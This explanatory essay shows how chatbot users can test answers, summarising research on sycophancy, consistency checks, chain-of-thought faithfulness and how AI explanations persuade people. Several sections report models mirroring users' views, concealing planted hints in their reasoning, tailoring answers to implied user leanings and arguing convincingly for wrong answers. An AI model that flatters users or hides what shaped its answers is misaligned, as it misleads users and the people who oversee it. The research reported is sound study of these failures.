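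Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on moral disputes, comparisons of two written answers, and debate questions, with 500 items of each kind. On the moral disputes, the average score ranged from 0.13 (a ratio of about 1.3) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 (a ratio of about 3.3) for Mistral Large 3. On the comparisons of written answers, Mistral averaged 1.35 (a ratio of about 22). Remarks that expressed more certainty generally moved the models further, especially when phrased as instructions ("Consider that it's certainly A"). Parikh found less agreement with the more confident tag, but the remarks in the two studies differ in form, and questions tended to have the weakest effect in Bhalla and Gligorić's study.

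The score is an imperfect measure of how much a model's answers shift, because it depends on which answer is the reference. If a model says yes 90% of the time after one remark and 50% after its opposite, its score is 0.26 with "yes" as the reference. The score rises to 0.70 if the reference is "no", because the shares are then 10% and 50%. Scores are still comparable between models if the questions and reference answers are the same.

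Telling a model to ignore the user's opinion is less reliable than leaving the opinion out. On the debate questions, an instruction that included "Do not be sycophantic" reduced the effect in some models but increased it in Llama 4 Scout. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked better. With ten worked examples of that reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6's score after high-certainty remarks fell from 1.40 to 0.02. The same examples made Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to disagree with such remarks, disagree more. A user can make the comparison without a special prompt by posing as someone with the opposite view in a second fresh conversation.

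Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, ran that comparison on 13 models and 38 topics, in Brazilian Portuguese. Another model played users who supported a claim, opposed it or had no view, and each conversation lasted five turns. The researchers counted a topic as mirrored if the model ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent. When the simulated users kept asking for the model's opinion, the median model mirrored them on 50% of topics, with a range from 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Mistral Large 3. The median rose to 79% when the users argued their side instead. Most of the topics were contested questions of politics or philosophy. All nine of the larger models held their position on the shape of the Earth when users kept asking, so a reversal test on the canal would probably find less mirroring than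 these medians.

Developers can also train a model to pass this kind of test. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected a model's answers to plain questions, then trained it to give the same answers when the user suggested a wrong one. This made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models harder to sway without making them less accurate on plain questions. But the training also preserves the model's own mistakes, so if it is wrong about the canal when asked neutrally, it learns to give the same wrong answer when the user offers an opinion. A model that passes the test isn't taking its answer from the user, but the answer can still be false.

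### Negations and consequences

The user can also ask "Is the Pacific end further west than the Atlantic end?" A reliable AI that said yes to the original question would say no to this one. Answering yes to both would suggest that the AI tends to agree with whichever claim is in the question.

In Parikh's results, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 answered yes 79% of the time, averaged over the two options, when the neutral question named both. If that rate held for each option, at least 58% of the pairs (79 + 79 − 100) were yes to both, calling each option better than the other. Those answers may have meant that either choice was fine, but with only "yes" and "no" available, they contradicted each other.

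Asking about a logical consequence of an answer tests whether the answer fits with the rest of what the model has learned. If the Pacific end of the Panama Canal is further east than the Atlantic end, then Panama City, near the Pacific entrance, must be east of Colón, near the Atlantic one. A model might have learned the canal fact as isolated trivia and still place the two cities the wrong way round. Questions about the cities may draw on different training text from questions about the canal, so they are more likely than a paraphrase to expose an error.

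Fluri and his co-authors generalized all these checks. If questions are related in a known way, their true answers must be too, and anyone can check that without knowing the answers. They tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), Leela's evaluations of such equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A beginner can see that at least one evaluation in each of those pairs is wrong, but still shouldn't trust their own evaluation over Leela's.

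GPT-4 did worse. Its forecasts for an event and for the opposite of that event should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of pairs. The researchers then told it to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Large contradictions fell to 2.9%, but large differences between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Asking a model to make two answers agree can therefore improve its results on one check without making it more consistent in general.

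If an AI gives contradictory answers to a yes or no question and its exact negation, exactly one answer is right, but the contradiction doesn't show which. If the answers are consistent, either both are right or both are wrong. Even with more questions, the answers can all be consistent and wrong. The canal user holds three consistent beliefs that are all false: that the Pacific end is further west, that a ship bound for the Pacific finishes further west than it started, and that Panama City is west of Colón.

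Failing a check is therefore more informative than passing it, much as low agreement is more informative than high. Suppose, for illustration, that a model passes the negation check 95% of the time when its first answer is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. A pass would raise the chance that the AI is right about the canal from 79% to 84%, and a failure would lower it to 39%.

Coherence does go with accuracy to some extent across models. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten logical checks on models' forecasts and compared the results with what later happened. Models with fewer and smaller contradictions tended to forecast more accurately, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the set of questions and the measure of inconsistency. The most informative checks involved conditional probabilities, such as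 whether the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A equals the chance of both. One of these had correlations of 0.69 to 0.92. The two checks that are easiest for a chatbot user to run were less informative, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.61 for paraphrase and −0.36 to 0.67 for negation.

These correlations might help someone choose a model, but they don't show whether a particular coherent answer is true. Better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which accounts for part of the relationship. When Paleka and his co-authors adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably more accurate. They also point out that a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance passes the paraphrase and negation checks perfectly.

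### Questioning a copy about one step

A user can also test the reasons an AI gives for its answer. Suppose the model explains that the Panama Canal runs from north-west to south-east from the Atlantic to the Pacific. In a fresh conversation, the user can ask which way a ship travels when it passes through the canal from the Atlantic, without mentioning the dispute. A reliable model would again say south-east.

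In the fresh conversation, the model has not seen the argument and has no conclusion to support. If it judges the step differently there, it may have adjusted the step in the original argument to suit its conclusion, or it may have used a word in two senses.

As an example of the second fault, suppose a model claims that a trip from the 1st to the 15th of a month lasts 16 days, because there are eight days from the 1st to the 8th and eight more from the 8th to the 15th. Both counts are correct if they include their first and last days, but then they both count the 8th. If the second count leaves out the 8th, it comes to seven. If the user challenges a step in the same chat, the model can switch to whichever meaning supports that step. A copy can't do this if the user asks it only how many days there are from the 8th to the 15th and whether that includes the 8th. Either answer, eight with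 the 8th or seven without it, shows the user where the argument fails.

Researchers who study debates between AI systems call this cross-examination. In their version, a debater can question a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later argument. This works less well when a step in the argument is false but the model has learned it as true, because the copy has the same training and will probably agree. An ambiguous question can also make a sound model look inconsistent, because two copies may interpret it differently.

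### When a weak examiner gets strong evidence

In an interactive proof, an examiner with limited ability questions a much more powerful answerer it doesn't trust. The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if rearranging the dots of one turns it into the other. A chain of four dots and a star of four dots each have three lines, but they aren't isomorphic because only the star has a dot with three lines attached. In large graphs, a difference can be very hard to find.

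If the answerer claims that two large graphs are isomorphic, it can prove this by giving the rearrangement. It's less obvious how it could prove that no rearrangement exists. As *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991) observes, no efficient proof of this was known before the interactive one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 25* presents the method as a professor testing graduate students:

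1. The professor secretly picks one of the two graphs at random.
2. The professor rearranges its dots at random and shows the students the result.
3. The students say which graph the professor started from.

If the graphs differ, students with unlimited computing power can always tell which one was rearranged. If they are isomorphic, the rearranged graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the students have a 50% chance of being right, however clever or dishonest they are. Their chance of getting through ten rounds by luck is 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1,024, so a professor who started at even odds can be 99.9% sure that the claim is true without understanding how the graphs differ.

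Passing the test is strong evidence because the students would almost certainly fail if the claim were false, but this holds only if the professor's choice stays secret. In the lecture's example, students who could see the choice could give the right answer for any two graphs, and the likelihood ratio would drop to 1. A user who reveals the expected answer in a question weakens the probe in the same way.

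Some chatbot claims do allow a test like the professor's. If a model claims it can tell two colleagues' writing apart, the user can toss a coin to choose a colleague, paste an unpublished, unsigned passage by that colleague into a fresh conversation with labelled samples from both, and ask who wrote it. If the subject matter doesn't give the author away, a model that can't tell them apart will be right only half the time.

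The claim about the canal is different, because a model with a false belief about it doesn't have to guess. A model that has learned that the Pacific end is further west can answer questions about ships, compass directions and cities as consistently as one that has learned the truth. The user needs a fact from outside the model to catch that error, such as the longitude of Panama City in an atlas.

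## Asking for reasons, and which reasons can be checked

When re-asking and rewording both miss an error, asking for reasons can show the user which fact to check against an outside source to catch it. For example, a user might ask why the Pacific end of the Panama Canal is further east than the Atlantic end. The model might reply that it compared the longitudes of Panama City, near the Pacific entrance, at about 79.5° west, and Colón, near the Atlantic entrance, at about 79.9° west.

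This reply makes a claim about Panama and a claim about the model, that it compared two longitudes to reach its answer. The claim about the model may be false, since the model could have learned the canal fact as trivia and produced the longitudes only when the user asked. Even then, the longitudes would support "yes" just as well, because the user can assess that argument wherever it came from.

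Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer. It matters most when the user can't check those reasons and has to rely on the model's account of how it reached the answer.

### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Many people read it as a record of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that about a quarter of recent research papers using chains of thought treated them that way, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

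Researchers usually can't see which considerations produced an answer, so they plant one and look for it in the reasoning. Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023 and found that suggested answers swayed models without appearing in their explanations. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied a later version to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
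2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

If the model switches to B and gives only reasons from chemistry, it has left out something that probably caused the switch.

The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, it found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young found a higher average, 70%, over 10,276 switched answers, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended on the kind of hint and on how Young scored the reasoning. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning openly depended on the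 hint. The other searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed about the wrong option | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 54% | 97% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as correct | 70% | 60% |
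| An automatic grader expects it | 78% | 81% |
| A leaked answer key gives it | 79% | 88% |

The professor's opinion shows why the methods differ, since nearly every chain of thought mentioned it but only about half presented it as a reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% for acknowledging hints in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. These percentages are not fixed properties of a model. By Claude's judgement, models least often acknowledged the hint that they had already given that answer, and asking twice in the same chat influences a model in much the same way.

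Most users read the answer and little of the reasoning before it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested, and searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint. In 55% of cases the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 12% they appeared in neither. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers.

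These counts show that an answer's failure to mention a hint is only weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Suppose the user mentioned their own view of the canal and wants to know whether it swayed the reply. In Young's cases, 67% of the answers that followed a hint didn't mention it. Even if unswayed answers never mentioned a hint, an answer that doesn't mention it would be only 1.5 times as likely from an unswayed model as from a swayed one (1/0.67). Comparing answers from conversations with and without the user's view is a much better test.

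### When a model has to show its working

Newer models also conceal simple hints. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, each on 60 science questions it could normally answer. When a wrong answer was planted in data attached to the question, GPT-5.5 chose that answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer when given no hint. The smallest increase was 3 points, for gpt-oss-120b and one of Nvidia's models.

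The result changed when the model had to work the hint out. One hint read "(X + D) mod 4", with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which points to option C. For most of the models, concealed use of such hints fell to about chance. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed them, but nearly always showed the calculation. This is probably because a model can do only so much calculation before it writes its next word, and has to write out anything longer in its reasoning. Some models may also have failed to decode the hint or declined to use it, and the experiment couldn't separate these possibilities.

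METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with older models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, clues to the answers, and a prompt that pushed them to use the clues. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written working, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the working nor mentioned the clue.

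A long calculation in the reasoning is therefore more likely to have contributed to the answer than a one-line reason is. A reason given for the canal answer is weaker evidence of how the model reached it, because a model can recall the answer in one step and then add any reason. Models also differ in how much they can work out without writing. In the tests by Dhoot and colleagues, most models needed written working to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 was almost as accurate without it.

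Users can also influence an answer without stating an opinion. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information that either stated or only implied a user's leanings, such as liberal or conservative politics. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails. When answers followed the user's leanings, all 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer if the leanings were only implied, and also if the information came from a tool. Notes from a chatbot's memory may raise the same problem, since they also come from outside the user's message.

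Asking for more openness gave mixed results. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. In seven models, this narrowed the gap between how open they were about information from tools and about information in the user's message. In four others, it widened the gap. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about the user's message.

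### Is an omission the same as a false report?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats every omission as unfaithfulness. Any explanation in words compresses a very large computation, so it leaves things out even if everything it includes is accurate. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test in three small models and replaced each with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

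They also sampled the explanations repeatedly. For the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% in Google's Gemma 3 4B and below 50% in the other two models. Repetition made little difference for hints hidden in attached data or in formatting. A user normally reads only one explanation, which could be much less likely than 90% to mention the hint. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be about 90%.

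The objection is right that a failed hint test doesn't make the stated reasons false. But an incomplete account still misleads a user who wants to know everything that influenced an answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that automatic metrics for detecting unfaithful reasoning fail on questions that the model gets wrong, which is where the user most needs them.

If you ask "why?" after the model has answered, the new explanation can't have produced that answer. At best, it accurately restates the earlier reasons, which may include a mistake, such as "I assumed that the Pacific end must be further west".

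### Following the argument or judging the arguer

The user can set the model's history aside and treat its reasons as an argument. Goldman distinguished two ways an expert's argument can justify a listener's belief. One is direct argumentative justification, in which the listener has good grounds for accepting the premises and for thinking that they strongly support the conclusion. The canal user has this after looking up both cities' longitudes in an atlas, if they know that fewer degrees west means further east.

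In indirect argumentative justification, the listener can't assess an argument's premises or how well they support its conclusion. The listener instead infers from how well someone argues that this person is the better expert, and therefore that their conclusion is probably true. Goldman's example is a debate in which one expert answers all the evidence the other offers, while the other never manages a reply. He gave less weight to quick and smooth replies, because a witness can be coached to give them without knowing the subject.

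The indirect kind is an inference to the best explanation, which assumes that expertise is the most likely cause of the performance. But a language model may perform well because its training has made it fluent on almost any subject. It can write a polished defence of whichever answer it has given, will defend a wrong option on request, and writes false sentences as quickly as true ones. If fluency is as common with wrong answers as with right ones, its likelihood ratio is 1.

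The model winning the argument is also weak evidence that it is right. Goldman's listener watches two experts compete, but the canal user is one of the debaters, usually the less practised one, and should expect to run out of replies whether or not the model is right. Levy's warning about skilled debaters applies too, because a chatbot is prepared for every debate. A poor performance by the model is more informative, because if it contradicts itself or gives a longitude that the atlas shows to be wrong, the user has found a definite fault.

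Goldman also separated the statements in an argument by whether the listener can check them. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and a novice can't tell whether they are true, even if the novice understands them. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and a novice may be able to check them, immediately or later. Goldman thought that esoteric statements make up much of a typical expert's argument. A chatbot user who gets an esoteric reason can ask for one that is easier to check. For example, someone who knows no geology can't judge the claim that "the bend in the isthmus reflects its tectonic history", but can look up a longitude in an atlas.

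### A plausible explanation that settles nothing

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found models defending contradictory answers without any planted hint. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of them, it reasoned that the river is in India, north of the equator, and the salt flat is in Argentina, south of the equator. They also asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The right answer is "yes", but the model said "no" in 126 of 200 attempts.

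A user who believes that the salt flat is further south might see only one of the replies to that second question. In it, the model explains that the salt flat is in Argentina, that the river is in India, and that the two are on different continents and very far apart. It concludes that neither is south of the other in a meaningful sense. If the user looks up each place, they will find that every geographical fact in the explanation is true.

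The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a place can be far from another and still be south of it. The user can discover this by swapping the two names. The same facts would equally support "no" to the reversed question, so they can't show which place is further south. The places' hemispheres are a better reason, because an argument based on them fails when the names are swapped.

The canal user's own reason has a similar fault. The Pacific as a whole does lie west of the Americas, but that doesn't show which way the coast runs at Panama. Looking up the ocean's location would confirm the premise without correcting the mistake.

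Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models, now old, from several developers on 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. The share of pairs with a systematic contradiction of this kind ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for GPT-4o mini. In one of the most common patterns, the model changed the facts rather than the standard of comparison, for example by giving the same film different release dates in the two conversations. A user who saw one of those explanations could catch the error by looking up the date. It isn't certain that the models settled on an answer first and then found reasons for it, since rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, but in either case the explanation doesn't settle the question.

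### Which reasons to ask for

Reasons differ in how much work they take to check and how much a successful check proves. The table ranks five kinds, starting with those that usually give the most proof for the least work.

| Reason | How to check it | Typical cost | What a successful check shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation | Redo it on a calculator | Seconds | The result follows from the inputs | Whether they are the right inputs and the right formula |
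| Code that runs | Run it, then try a case with a known answer | Minutes | What the program outputs | Whether the program answers the question |
| A quotation | Find it in the source and read around it | Minutes | The source contains the words | Whether the source is right |
| A step in a proof | Work through it, or ask a fresh conversation about it | Minutes to hours | That step follows | Every other step |
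| A causal story | Find a prediction that a rival story wouldn't make | Days, or impossible | The story survived one test | Whether another cause explains the same facts |

Suppose a user thinks that a debt growing by 3% a month grows by 36% in a year, and a model says 42.6%. The model's reason is that 1.03 to the twelfth power is about 1.426. The user can check this on a calculator in a few seconds and see that their own figure was too low because it left out the interest on earlier interest. The calculation doesn't show that the lender adds interest to the debt each month, which the user can only check in the contract.

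Code can settle questions that would take too long by hand, but the user has to run it, because a model that writes a program and states its output without running it has only predicted the output. For example, a short program that counts the Fridays falling on the 13th in 2026 returns 3. The user can check it by running it for 2025, which had one, and then finding the three 2026 dates in a calendar (in February, March and November).

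A quotation lets the user rely on another source instead of the model, which is useful if they trust that source more. A link alone isn't enough, because the page may not contain the quoted words. The user should also read the sentences around the quotation, since a writer may quote a view to reject it.

Proofs are harder to spot-check, because one bad step can ruin the argument. If one step of a ten-step proof is faulty, a user who checks three steps at random will miss it 70% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models used illogical steps to make speculative answers to hard mathematics problems look rigorously proved. The same models called those steps illogical when asked about them separately, so users have good reason to ask a fresh copy of the model about any step they can't judge.

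Causal stories come last because they are easy to produce and hard to test. If a loaf fails to rise, a model's explanation could be a cold kitchen, old yeast or too much salt, and each would fit the flat loaf equally well. To test whether the cold was to blame, the user could bake again in a warm place with the same yeast and amount of salt. That takes most of a day, and other things may change in the meantime. Nobody can run such a test on an event that happened only once, such as the fall of a government.

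The ranking suggests that asking "why?" is less useful than asking for one fact that the user could look up and that would be different if the answer were wrong. For the canal, the model would give the two longitudes. The evidence then comes from the atlas, regardless of how fluently the model wrote or whether it really used those numbers.

### An unfaithful explanation that settles the question

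Suppose a user believes that 8,051 is prime, meaning that its only whole-number factors are 1 and itself. A model says that it isn't prime and explains how it found the factors. It says it noticed that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². Any difference of two squares, a² − b², equals (a − b)(a + b), so 8,051 is 83 × 97.

Suppose instead that the user had earlier pasted in notes listing 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, and that the model copied them and made up the account of the squares afterwards. A researcher running a hint test would mark the explanation as unfaithful because it leaves out the notes the answer came from.

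The user can multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051, which proves that 8,051 isn't prime. The proof doesn't depend on where the factors came from or on anything the model claimed about itself. It therefore holds even though the user first thought the number was prime, didn't know how to find factors and received a false account of how the model found them.

If the notes had listed the wrong factors, the same check would have shown the error. The explanation that the salt flat isn't south of the river "in a meaningful sense" has no step that a wrong answer would certainly fail.

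### Can a less able user judge the reasons?

An obvious objection to asking for reasons is that a user who knows less than the AI is badly placed to judge its arguments. According to Goldman, a novice usually lacks some of the expert's premises, the skill to judge how well the premises support the conclusion, and knowledge of the objections. Levy adds that anyone settling a dispute between experts for themselves would need much of the experts' expertise.

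One reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could find the factors of 8,051 in their heads, but anyone who can multiply can confirm them. Levy similarly concedes in a footnote that choosing between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, partly because the person choosing can build on whatever the experts agree about. The canal user and the model agree that longitude measures how far east a place is, so they only have to look up two longitudes.

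This advantage depends on the question. If the model claims that 8,053 is prime, there is no pair of factors for it to show. The user would have to try dividing by all 24 primes up to 89 or trust a program to do it. One example can prove that something exists, but proving that it doesn't exist may require ruling out every possibility. "This drug has no dangerous interactions" is much harder to check than "this drug interacts with warfarin", which a user can find in a leaflet.

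Which reasons can be checked also depends on the user. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) criticises the literature that followed Goldman for treating novices as all alike. It distinguishes novices by how well they can assess the content of a message and how well they can assess its source. Someone who is good with numbers but knows little history should ask for calculations where possible, and be wary of their own verdict on a historical argument.

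Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also draw on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who found in a review of the evidence that people assess messages partly by whether they fit what they already believe. This is usually sensible, but in a disagreement the user's belief is itself in question. A user asking about the Panama Canal, whose mental map wrongly puts Panama City west of Colón, will reject the claim that it is to the east if they judge it against that map. The check has to use evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed belief.

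A user who judges arguments imperfectly can still learn from checking them. Suppose, using invented rates, that a user finds fault with 60% of the arguments for wrong answers and 20% of the arguments for right answers. An argument that passes the user's check then has a likelihood ratio of 2 (80% divided by 40%). On the canal question, a pass would raise the odds that the model is right from 27 to 7 to 54 to 7, a chance of 89%. A failed check has a ratio of 1/3 and would lower the chance to 56%. If the user finds fault with both kinds of argument equally often, both ratios are 1 and the check provides no evidence about the canal.

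## When wrong explanations persuade people

The rates at which that user found fault with arguments were invented, but researchers have shown real people right and wrong answers from an AI, with and without explanations, and recorded which ones they accepted. In most of these experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

An explanation helps a user tell the two apart only if it raises acceptance of right answers by more than it raises acceptance of wrong ones. Call the difference between the two rises, in percentage points, the discrimination gain:

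**discrimination gain = rise in acceptance of right answers − rise in acceptance of wrong answers**

Suppose explanations raise acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% and of wrong answers from 40% to 50%. The gain is the difference between the two rises, 15 points minus 10, or 5 points. If both had risen by 10 points, the gain would be zero.

An explanation can improve a user's accuracy even when its discrimination gain is zero. If an AI is right on 90% of yes or no questions, a 10-point rise in acceptance of both right and wrong answers adds 9 points to the user's accuracy and takes away 1. But the user could do at least as well by accepting every answer without reading it. A user who disagrees with the AI about the Panama Canal wants to know whether that particular answer is wrong, and an explanation with no discrimination gain doesn't help them tell.

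### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers and came with a reply from "Theta", a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The replies included a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations after the researchers told it which answer to defend. The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's.

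| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6, a discrimination gain of 6.4 points. With sources, it raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7, a gain of −2.2. Each percentage is based on 308 replies, so chance alone would typically shift the gain by about 5 points, and neither gain is clearly different from zero.

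Sources did better. Adding them to an answer with no explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0, a combined improvement of 16.2 points. When the answer already had an explanation, adding sources produced a combined improvement of 7.6 points.

When shown answers without explanations, people accepted more wrong ones than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The experiment is therefore a fair model of a user with a mistaken belief, though it is harder than a typical test of people's judgement. People accepted an explained answer 78.2% of the time if it was right and 82.8% if it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 0.94, so on these questions being convinced was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

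Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of people wrote a question they would like to ask. When the wrong answer came with an explanation, only 28% did, and people were also more confident in their final answers.

The sources were real web pages that tended to be accurate, so anyone who opened them had a good chance of finding the mistake. But 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, which could account for some of the difference. People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

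Three of the explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, so the share is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. With only three contradictory explanations, the difference might be partly due to those particular questions.

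A follow-up ruled that out. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 604 people, in which half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained contradictions. People accepted 85.2% of the consistent answers and 62.3% of the inconsistent ones. Whether the answer was right had no reliable effect on acceptance.

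So people notice contradictions and respond to them, but this protects them only if contradictions are more common in explanations of wrong answers. This was true in the first experiment, where three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction and none of the 12 explanations of right answers did. The other nine explanations of wrong answers had no contradiction to warn the reader.

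### More persuasive and longer explanations

Theta's wrong explanations were written on request, whereas *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own mistakes. In the study, 320 people read short profiles of real individuals and judged whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They were also shown a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had been asked to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

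People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. A persuasive explanation had a similar but less certain effect. An extreme explanation had a smaller effect, perhaps because people distrusted it, and it slowed their decisions. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups.

The reason seems to be that reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. The discrimination gain was therefore zero or negative, and people who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to ignore it. The researchers had not planned this comparison before collecting the data, but it fits the lack of any improvement in accuracy. Participants followed more of the wrong predictions even though they learned the true outcome after every decision, which chatbot users seldom do.

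Length can make an explanation more convincing without making it more useful. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answers, and 82% of these agreed with the model's. That figure combines replies with and without explanations, so it doesn't show whether explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The probabilities that the models themselves assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

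In a second experiment, the models wrote long explanations, short ones, or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident when the explanations were longer, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not measurably improve. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, a difference that could be chance. A user who asks for more detail will probably feel more certain whether or not the answer is right.

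People did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models in this study are old, and a chatbot's wording may not match its internal probability. Users can roughly estimate that probability without relying on the wording by re-asking the question several times and counting how often the answers agree.

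The participants weren't experts, and overruling the model didn't help them. When they rejected the model's answer on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### Models that argue for a chosen answer

In these experiments, people read one reply and could not answer back. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, instead let people chat with a persuader while taking a ten-question quiz with money for right answers. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who earned a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the researchers secretly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. A control group took the quiz alone.

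People who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. This rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Each question had only two options, so Claude raised acceptance of right answers by 12.2 points and of wrong answers by 15.1. The discrimination gain, which is the first increase minus the second, was −2.9 points. Human persuaders raised both by 7.8 points, a gain of zero. In a second study with somewhat different questions, DeepSeek v3 raised acceptance of right answers by 8.3 points and of wrong answers by 17.5, a gain of −9.2.

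These gains slightly understate how much the models help, because people who are already right 70% of the time have less room to improve than to get worse. Comparing odds avoids this problem. Claude roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the answer it argued for, whether that answer was right (from 2.4 to 4.7) or wrong (from 0.42 to 0.81). DeepSeek multiplied the odds by about 1.7 for right answers and 2.2 for wrong ones.

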